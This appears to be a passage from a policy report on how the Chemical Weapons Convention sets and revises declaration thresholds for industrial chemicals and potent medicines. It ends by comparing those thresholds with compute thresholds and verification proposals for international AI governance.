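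The general purpose criterion still covers any quantity. The Bratislava workshop concluded that technical change was making the criterion more important and that every state needed a national law to enforce it. But police cannot use the criterion to find out that a small facility exists, so it cannot fully replace declarations.

### Medicines made in small amounts

Highly active pharmaceutical ingredients work in very small doses, so a factory can supply a large market without making many tonnes. They include powerful opioids used in anaesthesia and toxins used against cancer.

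Two hundred tonnes of a medicine is enough for 400 million 500-milligram tablets, a plausible output for a common painkiller. If a dose is one milligram, the same 200 tonnes would provide 200 billion doses. A factory that made a billion one-milligram doses a year would produce one tonne.

Some of these medicines are made in even smaller amounts. The Board reported batches of up to 3 kg for cancer drugs that use an antibody to carry a toxin to a tumour. A factory would need to make more than 66,000 such batches to reach 200 tonnes. The Board also expected medicine tailored to individual patients to increase the number of small batches.

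These factories deserve attention for their equipment and staff as well as their products. Companies build them with strict containment to protect workers, and the Board noted that they can resemble Schedule 1 facilities. A laboratory must declare if it makes more than 100 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research. A specialist drug factory making unlisted chemicals does not have to declare until it exceeds 200 tonnes a year, two million times as much, unless they are PSF chemicals.

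The A15 score does not correct this, because the Secretariat scores only sites that are already open to inspection. If a potent ingredient comes from a large site that also makes bulk chemicals, the state has to declare the site anyway. The sites missing from the system are those that specialise in potent ingredients.

However, the Board stressed the "considerable difference" between a potent medicine and a useful weapon, and recommended judging each drug individually on factors including its cost, the amount produced and how it enters the body. The 2015 working group wrote that a low-volume site "may or may not be relevant". The case for a lower threshold is strong only for some of these medicines.

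The Industry Cluster's consultations still covered potent ingredients in 2024, nine years after Timperley's briefing. The issue has probably taken this long because deciding which medicines to include is hard and governments are reluctant to burden drug companies over chemicals that save lives.

### What could replace or supplement tonnage

The simplest remedy is to lower the 200-tonne threshold, which would keep a test that companies understand. But a modest cut would miss the makers of potent medicines. To include a factory that makes one tonne a year, governments would have to cut the threshold by more than 99 per cent, which would also bring in a great many harmless small firms.

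If the inspection threshold fell too, each site would be inspected less often unless the OPCW paid for more inspections. Adding 1,000 sites to the 4,441 now open to inspection would lengthen the average interval between visits from 32 years to about 40. The 2015 working group limited this effect by calling for a review only of the thresholds for highly relevant chemicals.

A threshold based on how easily a site could be converted to weapons production would address governments' concerns more directly than one based on tonnage. Governments could require declarations from any site with versatile equipment, including flow systems that can make several products. Officials would then have to assess each site's equipment, the same problem negotiators faced over "capable" facilities in 1991, and companies would have to reveal more about their processes. A rule that covered every flow reactor would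 also include university laboratories that pose little risk.

The working group suggested a smaller step, similar to Mathews's 2008 proposal: adding the type of process and type of plant to existing declarations. Even this seemed difficult, since the group doubted that governments would agree to broad changes in the short term. For 3D printing, the Board advised the Secretariat to consult the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of states that coordinate export controls. Their experience could help define equipment, although controlling exports differs from declaring every user.

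**Potency.** The treaty already seems to take some account of potency in its very low thresholds for BZ. Governments could extend this to unlisted chemicals by dividing them into potency classes. For a site that makes several chemicals, they could divide the output in each class, q, by the threshold for that class, T, and add the results. The state would declare the site if:

q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + q₃/T₃ > 1

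The thresholds and outputs in this example are invented.

| Potency | Threshold | Site's output | Output divided by threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 200 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 0.5 |
| Medium | 1 tonne | 300 kg | 0.3 |
| High | 10 kg | 3 kg | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

The site makes about 100 tonnes in total, which is below the current 200-tonne threshold, but it would have to declare under the weighted rule.

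The main difficulty is sorting the chemicals by toxicity. For many, there is no reliable data on how toxic they are to people, and companies would dispute borderline cases. An official ranking of unlisted chemicals by potency could also help someone looking for a new weapon. Governments may already have some of the information. In 2018 the Board noted that experts had ranked toxic industrial chemicals by toxicity, physical state and amount produced, but that the results were usually not public. It made the general assumption that about 5 per cent of these chemicals belonged in the class of extremely high concern.

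The Secretariat could target inspections better without changing any tonnage threshold. The working group recommended giving more weight to the most relevant product groups and checking public information before visiting sites that make goods such as perfumes, glues or starch. It also wanted governments to exempt some producers altogether, and suggested makers of methanol, urea, formaldehyde, the fuel additive MTBE, ordinary soap, and food and drink.

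If exemptions removed a quarter of the sites now open to inspection, the average interval between visits to the rest would fall from 32 years to about 24, but less information would be available about the exempt sites. An exempt company that began making something else would have to declare, and its government would have to notice the change. Better use of public information would also require specialist staff to check it. Most importantly, inspectors cannot use targeting to select sites below the declaration threshold.

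A low declaration threshold for a short list of potent chemicals, with no routine inspections, would fill that gap with a moderate burden. The 30-tonne rule for PSF chemicals already works in much the same way. Governments would have to agree on the list, and drug companies would have to trust the OPCW with information about products that competitors might want to copy. Other sites would be inspected as often as before, and the Secretariat would at least know where the specialist factories are.

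## Revising a threshold or a site-selection rule

Setting a lower threshold for makers of potent medicines would require changing Part IX of the Verification Annex. The annexes have the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, so the Secretariat cannot alter a tonnage on its own. Governments have mostly adjusted the surrounding system instead of changing the text.

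| Route | Who has to agree | What it has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full amendment | A majority of all members, with no vote against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour | Nothing so far |
| Simplified procedure for the annexes | The Executive Council, if no state objects; otherwise the Conference of the States Parties | Saxitoxin transfers, the conversion of old weapons plants, Schedule 1 |
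| Guidelines | The Conference | Which mixtures, intermediates and polymers count |
| Secretariat practice | The Director-General, after consulting member states | How the Secretariat selects OCPFs |
| Budget | The Conference | How many inspections take place |

### Full amendment and the simplified procedure

Any state can propose an amendment under Article XV, the text of which is in *Article XV Amendments* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A special Amendment Conference can meet only if at least a third of the members, or 65 of 193, support further consideration within 30 days. At least 97 members must then vote for the amendment, with none against. The amendment takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, so wide support can delay it. If 150 states vote in favour, late ratification by any one of them delays the amendment for all 193 members.

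The simplified procedure for the annexes needs no ratification:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
3. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
4. If even one state objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
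5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

A single vote against a full amendment defeats it, whereas a single objection under the simplified procedure only sends the proposal to the Conference, which treats it as a matter of substance. Under Article VIII, the Conference should seek consensus on such matters, but if it cannot reach consensus, it may decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

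### Whether a tonnage is a technical matter

Every change to the Schedules goes through the simplified procedure. A change to the Verification Annex qualifies only if it concerns "matters of an administrative or technical nature", and the rules on challenge inspections never qualify. The industrial tonnages are in the Verification Annex, so anyone who proposed a new tonnage would first have to show that the change was technical.

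Opponents could argue that cutting the 200-tonne threshold for unlisted chemicals would place new legal duties on many companies and alter the balance that negotiators struck between inspection and trade.

There is some precedent for relaxing a rule. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, has medical and diagnostic uses, but the treaty originally required the sending and receiving governments to give 30 days' notice of every transfer. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) describes a September 1998 meeting where ten scientists from six countries discussed the toxin's legitimate uses and several explained how the transfer rules affected their work. Thirteen months after the meeting, a new treaty paragraph took effect that lets governments give notice as late as the moment of transfer for medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less.

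That paragraph contains a quantity threshold, which suggests that states can treat a threshold as technical. In 2005 the Conference told the Executive Council to act promptly on any request to amend the Schedule 1 production limits for a new medicine. The Council has a role in the simplified procedure but not in a full amendment, so the Conference seems to have taken the same view. However, both cases involve relaxing a rule for medical users, and governments might be less willing to treat a new burden on industry as technical.

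The second use of the procedure also relaxed a rule, the deadline of 29 April 2003 for states to finish converting old weapons plants to peaceful use. Libya could not meet it because it joined in 2004. In October 2004 the Executive Council recommended a later deadline for new members. The change was in force by January 2005, according to the OPCW (2005), and Libya could convert its plant to make vaccines and medicines.

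### Adding nerve agents in 2019

The only change to the Schedules so far followed the Novichok poisonings in Britain in 2018. On 16 October that year the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia proposed five families in late November. Both proposals included the agent used in Salisbury, according to CBW Events.

The Executive Council recommended the first proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day limit. On 25 February it voted on Russia's proposal but did not adopt it. Many delegations accepted four of its five families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1.

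On 9 April Russia objected to the first result and Burundi to the second. Russia's objection prevented the automatic approval of the Western proposal, and Burundi's kept the Russian one from being rejected. Both proposals now had to go to the Conference in November.

The four governments used the delay to consult that summer, and a modified Russian proposal followed in September, according to the decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The modified text has four numbered entries, so Russia probably dropped the disputed fifth family. On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed that no state needed to ratify them, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

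The process took nearly 20 months. Without Russia's objection, the first proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, roughly eight months earlier. The delay allowed the Conference to adopt a longer list that Russia also supported.

The change also cut the declaration threshold for the Novichok agents from 30 tonnes to 100 g for a civil laboratory, a factor of 300,000, without amending the quantities set for any category of chemical.

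States could use the same method for an industrial chemical such as phosphorus trichloride. Moving it from Schedule 3 to Schedule 2 would lower its declaration threshold from 30 tonnes to one and extend declarations to plants that process or consume it. Supporters of the move would have to explain why a bulk commodity belongs on a Schedule meant for chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, but they would not have to prove that a tonnage is a technical matter.

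### Why the tonnages have stayed the same

Apart from corrections of errors, the only changes since 1993 listed in the OPCW's current edition of the treaty concern saxitoxin, conversion and Schedule 1. The tonnages for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals are still those in the chairman's draft of June 1992.

Adding the Novichok agents to the schedules was unusually easy because they had killed someone, hardly anyone had a lawful use for them, and Russia and the Western governments both wanted some version of the change. A lower tonnage threshold for industry would lack that consensus, and it would create work for companies and officials in many of the 80 countries with declared sites. Any of those governments could object and force the Conference to decide.

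Supporters might still win a vote in the Conference, which votes when consensus fails. It did so on the budget the day after it adopted the Novichok decisions, according to CBW Events' *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership* (2019). But a new threshold would also bind the states that voted against it, and the OPCW would depend on their officials to find the additional plants. A government that had opposed the change could do this slowly or badly.

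### Changing the system without changing the figures

The Conference can change what companies count by adopting guidelines, as it did in its decisions on dilute mixtures and captive use. Guidelines do not have to go through the procedure in Article XV, but they also do not take effect for all members on a single date, so the American limit for Schedule 3 mixtures could still differ from the international one in 2026.

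The budget affects how many sites inspectors visit. Member states funded 127 OCPF inspections in 2011 and 169 in 2015. These inspections compete for money with the OPCW's other work. Verification of all kinds, including of weapons destruction, accounted for €29.1 million of a €67.8 million budget in 2017, according to *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

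In 2026 the Executive Council unanimously backed a revised budget for 2027 that would restore industry inspections to 241, the number before the pandemic. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that changes to that budget were on the Conference's agenda for 23 November. Going from 200 to 241 would increase inspections by about a fifth without any new duty to declare, though the next budget could just as easily reverse the increase.

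### Why the selection method is still interim

In September 2007 the Director-General told the Executive Council that his new draw of OCPFs was only an interim measure.

The 2011 revision of the site-selection method was quick, and no government had to vote for it or change its laws. Two ambassadors recommended it in a June report, the Council "noted" the report in July, and the Director-General published the new method in September, according to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011).

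The Director-General could not complete the site-selection rule alone, however, because it had to take account of member states' proposals "on a basis to be agreed", and only the governments could agree on that basis. More than two years after the Conference's deadline for doing so, the Bratislava workshop that Pearson described was still calling for states' role in the selection to be developed.

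The drafting of Part IX made this deadlock possible. The negotiators provided that inspections would start unless the Conference decided otherwise, and they let the Secretariat divide inspections between PSF plants and other plants if the Conference did not. They wrote no fallback for the proposals, so that part of the method remained missing when governments failed to agree.

Governments have had little reason to hurry, since inspections go ahead without an agreement. The interim status also lets the Director-General review the shares for the four pools every year. A method negotiated by all the members would probably be harder to adjust.

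### What the Review Conferences have done

The treaty requires special conferences, normally every five years, to review its operation. Paragraph 26 of Part IX required the first conference to re-examine the OCPF rules as part of a comprehensive review of industry verification and then recommend improvements.

In September 2002, 41 participants met in Bratislava to prepare for that conference. They asked whether 24 hours was long enough for an effective OCPF inspection and wanted more attention to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. They also wanted states with nothing to declare to say so. They thought it too early to amend the Schedules but advised governments to agree on a method for judging proposals before anyone made one. Such a method might have shortened the 2019 dispute over Russia's fifth family.

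The review conference opened in April 2003, a year after member states removed the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. IDSA describes budget problems at the time and lists national laws and universal membership among the main priorities. The review led to no change in the text of Part IX, and the 24-hour limit remains.

The 2008 conference had more visible results. It noted that it was desirable to direct OCPF inspections towards more relevant sites, and the Executive Council took up the point in 2010, before the 2011 revision. The concentration limit for Schedule 2A also followed within two years of the conference. Neither change amended the treaty's text. The 2018 and 2023 conferences ended without an agreed final document, so they produced no common position on industry verification for governments to build on.

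The next review conference is due in 2028. In November 2026, Britain asked the Conference for "substantial reform", going further than its October call to strengthen and update verification. It welcomed the return to 241 inspections but said that restoring the number "cannot be the extent of our ambition". Britain did not propose a new threshold or a change to the selection method in either statement.

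The same statements called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention, so consensus on a reform might be hard to reach. It may still be possible, because Russia and the governments that blamed it for the Salisbury attack agreed on a list of nerve agents in the decisions of 2019, only 20 months after the attack.

### The value and the cost of fixed figures

A fixed threshold lets a company decide once which products to track, then train its staff and set up its records accordingly. Governments can write the figures into law and compare declarations from year to year, knowing that a change in the threshold did not cause any rise in the number of declared sites.

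Even a small change to the treaty can require governments to amend their laws. The saxitoxin change concerned only milligrams of a single toxin. Finland timed its new law to take effect on the same day as the change, and was the first state to report having one, according to the OPCW (2000). Several other governments were still amending their laws in early 2000, months after the change took effect. A new tonnage threshold for unlisted chemicals would also require officials to search for plants in every country with a chemical industry.

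Keeping the figures fixed also protects the compromise reached in 1992 from changes in either direction. If some governments tried to lower the 200-tonne threshold to include makers of potent medicines, others could propose raising it to spare small firms, and the result might be fewer declarations.

The drawback is that coverage changes without anyone deciding to change it, as companies switch from bulk products to potent ones or their production grows past 200 tonnes.

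Keeping the thresholds stable seems worth this drawback for the precursors on Schedule 2, but less so for unlisted chemicals, where tonnage is only a proxy. A separate short list of potent chemicals would leave the 200-tonne threshold unchanged, so existing sites would keep their present rules. Governments would still have to add the list to Part IX, and they would probably first dispute whether the addition was a technical change.

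## What the chemical thresholds teach about thresholds for AI

Several proposals for international rules on AI use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. They borrow its declarations, inspectorate and challenge inspections, but contain much less about the quantities of chemicals that determine which sites report and which ones inspectors visit.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make one of the closest comparisons. They want governments to be able to halt the training of the most powerful AI models by restricting access to computing power. In their scheme, advanced chips take the place of precursors, since both have ordinary uses and regulators can control them before anyone makes a dangerous product. States would declare data centres, keep a register of chips and accept challenge inspections. The paper describes the Convention's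 Schedules but gives none of the tonnages. It also claims that the system makes weapons programmes difficult to keep secret, which seems too generous given how much Syria concealed after joining.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly on its work with industry. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The proposed organisation would therefore rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits as a second layer. They do not discuss quantity thresholds either.

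The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people, has published a draft treaty with numerical limits. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites the Convention as a precedent for declaring weapons plants, for challenge inspections and for national laws that bind companies. For the limits on AI training, its commentary instead cites the 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on American and Soviet underground nuclear tests and the 1922 limits on the size of warships.

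The Convention's industrial thresholds are a closer match, because they apply mostly to private companies doing lawful work.

### Thresholds for training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks.

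Two laws already set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26. The table compares these thresholds with the limits Scher and colleagues propose, one of which applies to chips. An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

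| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What follows above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Extra duties to assess and reduce risk |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Ban |
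| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Computing capacity of 16 H100s | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

### Reporting, inspection and degrees of danger

The European and Californian figures differ by a factor of ten, as do the declaration and inspection thresholds under Schedule 2, but this is a coincidence. The two laws apply in different places, and exceeding either figure does not open a data centre to international inspectors.

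Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, there is a range of quantities in which a state must declare a site but inspectors don't routinely visit it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no such range for AI. A developer must report any training run above 10^22 operations before starting it, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. The draft's ban on runs above 10^24 operations works like the Convention's one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals. Adding a range that requires only reporting would let governments see earlier which developers are approaching the inspection threshold, while revealing little secret information.

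The Convention's thresholds are also lower for more dangerous chemicals, whereas the European and Californian thresholds do not depend on what a model is for. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came closest to this. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The two differ by a factor of a thousand, as do the Convention's thresholds for Schedule 2 precursors and BZ.

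The draft treaty sets a lower limit for further training for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Anyone who starts from one of these models has less work left to do, much like a chemist who starts from a close precursor.

### Catching equipment by its capacity

Negotiators in Geneva settled for thresholds based on annual output because a chemical plant's capability was too hard to assess. An AI cluster's capacity is easier to assess, because an official can add up the published speeds of its chips without judging how versatile the equipment is.

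The limit of 16 H100s comes from a kind of calculation that the Convention's drafts never give. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, that many chips would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A developer could therefore cross the reporting threshold on undeclared chips, but breaking the ban would be impractical. Scher and colleagues also reasoned that few hobbyists would have to report, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

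Officials would still have to decide what counts as one cluster, just as they have to decide what counts as one chemical plant. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work together over a network. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they can, rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

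### Choosing which sites to inspect

The OPCW chooses sites to inspect by lot because it cannot visit thousands of them, but frontier AI training involves far fewer sites. If at most 100 models had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, the number above the European threshold must have been smaller, and inspectors could plausibly attend every training run above that threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that any inspections of data centres concentrate on the largest clusters and protect trade secrets.

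A low cap on inspections per country would make little sense for AI. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so the cap would limit inspections in the two countries that other governments most want to check.

Choosing inspection sites by lottery becomes relevant again if the threshold falls to small clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A register of every cluster above 16 chips would therefore have the same weakness as the OPCW's list of chemical plants, since inspectors could sample only the clusters that governments had found and declared.

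### Measuring a quantity that nobody can weigh

Inspectors at a chemical plant can weigh a drum and analyse its contents. Inspectors of a finished AI model can see its size but not how long its developer trained it, so they have to infer the training compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) refers to two kinds of estimate, one from hardware use and one from the training run's settings.

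The hardware estimate is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the precision used in the draft treaty. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. At 38 per cent it takes 9.7 × 10^24, which is just below it.

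The second estimate uses a common rule of thumb: training takes six operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers (parameters), for every fragment of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. Comparing the two estimates resembles a mass balance and has the same weakness, because both may depend on the developer's own records.

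The rules for counting could also move a company across a threshold without any change in what it does. Chips can perform more operations a second when they use less precise numbers, so Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement about whether to include the compute that a developer uses to improve a model after its main training, or to run it. The Conference had long arguments over similar questions about mixtures and intermediates.

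Small errors matter less for a developer far from the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 operations and the records show 10^26, the true figure is below the threshold only if the records overstate it by more than a factor of ten.

Establishing that the records are honest is harder. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and look for tampering, but it sets a separate goal of checking that the chips are not doing large-scale training. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort, including building special verification hardware. An inspectorate would also need staff who understand the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared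 with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at AI companies.

### Copies and better algorithms

When a plant consumes ten tonnes of a precursor, anyone who wants another ten tonnes has to obtain them. But a trained model can be copied without any further training compute, and the original stays intact. *Beyond the threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the same contrast with nuclear material, which governments can in principle guard after production. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can reliably recall them.

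Import and export totals would therefore be a poor guide to who has a dangerous model, though they could still help in tracing chips. Timing also matters more than it does for chemicals, because a report on past activity, like the one for unlisted chemicals, could arrive after the model had spread. The forecast required for Schedule 2 chemicals is a better precedent, and the advance report in the draft treaty works similarly.

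Compute thresholds also become outdated faster than tonnage thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 4 × 10^22 in five. The threshold for monitoring clusters would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, and the rules would begin to reach ordinary computers. This is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, a far more intrusive measure than any the Convention imposes on chemists.

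Progress is also uneven. According to the same 2024 estimate, a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), brought a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A threshold that fell by two-thirds every year would have been too high after that invention.

Changes in chemical production have weakened the threshold for unlisted chemicals in a comparable way, but over decades. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, whereas no new equipment lets a chemist make a tonne of agent from a few kilograms of precursor.

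Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in the compute used to train top models over fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year on average. As the largest training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold can therefore apply to more and more models. It can also miss new, efficient models that are as capable as the ones it covered earlier.

### Who can change the number

AI rules need a faster way to revise thresholds than the Convention has. The European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, who cite *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, whose initial members would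 be the United States and China, approved it.

That is much quicker than the 20 months it took to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but either country could still block a lasting change. An AI treaty could lower its threshold on a fixed timetable unless members voted to keep it where it was, using the same kind of default that started inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revising the compute threshold based on tests of what models can do. When a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute, officials would lower the threshold. They would not use the tests themselves as the trigger, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for.

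### The nuclear "significant quantity"

Nuclear inspectors have a figure with a firmer basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough nuclear material to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. Inspectors design their material accounting to detect the loss of that much.

Nobody can give an equivalent figure for AI because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, no one knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose 10^24 operations because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. They considered those models safe and wanted to leave some margin for better algorithms. They chose 10^22 partly because hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. Compute thresholds therefore resemble the 200 tonnes for unlisted chemicals much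 more than the 8 kg of plutonium, since the compute and chemical thresholds are both proxies that depend heavily on what industry already does.

This also limits what AI regulators can borrow from nuclear accounting. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes an AI version of the IAEA's inventories of nuclear material, in which companies would list the chips and other hardware in each data centre. Such a list could show that 1,000 chips were missing, but inspectors would still have no agreed figure for how many missing chips would matter.

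### The case for and against the precedent

The Convention's most useful lesson for AI regulators is to combine a broad prohibition with a narrow duty to report. Because the ban applies to any quantity, the thresholds only have to determine where officials look. *International Agreements on AI Safety* similarly describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. A filter can be rough if other rules cover what it misses and regulators can exempt what it wrongly catches after a closer check.

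Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere is an AI developer with a commercial interest in the rules, but the point is sound, and it also applies to tonnes of solvent. It is a stronger objection to a ban at a fixed threshold than to a duty to report. The specialists who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute.

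Andersson Sundén and colleagues overstate the contrast when they argue that dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. AI chips are closer to the ordinary chemical plants where the OPCW carries out most of its industry inspections than to sarin, though those inspections give only limited assurance.

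Political conditions may limit what an AI treaty could copy. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Three of the four highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the pattern supports their view that reporting duties are more feasible for frontier AI than deep access to systems and training data.

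Better access also makes secrets harder to protect. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and warns that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information. The negotiators in Geneva faced the same trade-off between access and commercial secrecy.

People drafting AI proposals should be most cautious about copying the Convention's challenge inspections, because no state has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Member states would still have to agree on how unusual a pattern must be to trigger one.

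Technical evidence alone may not settle such a figure. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.
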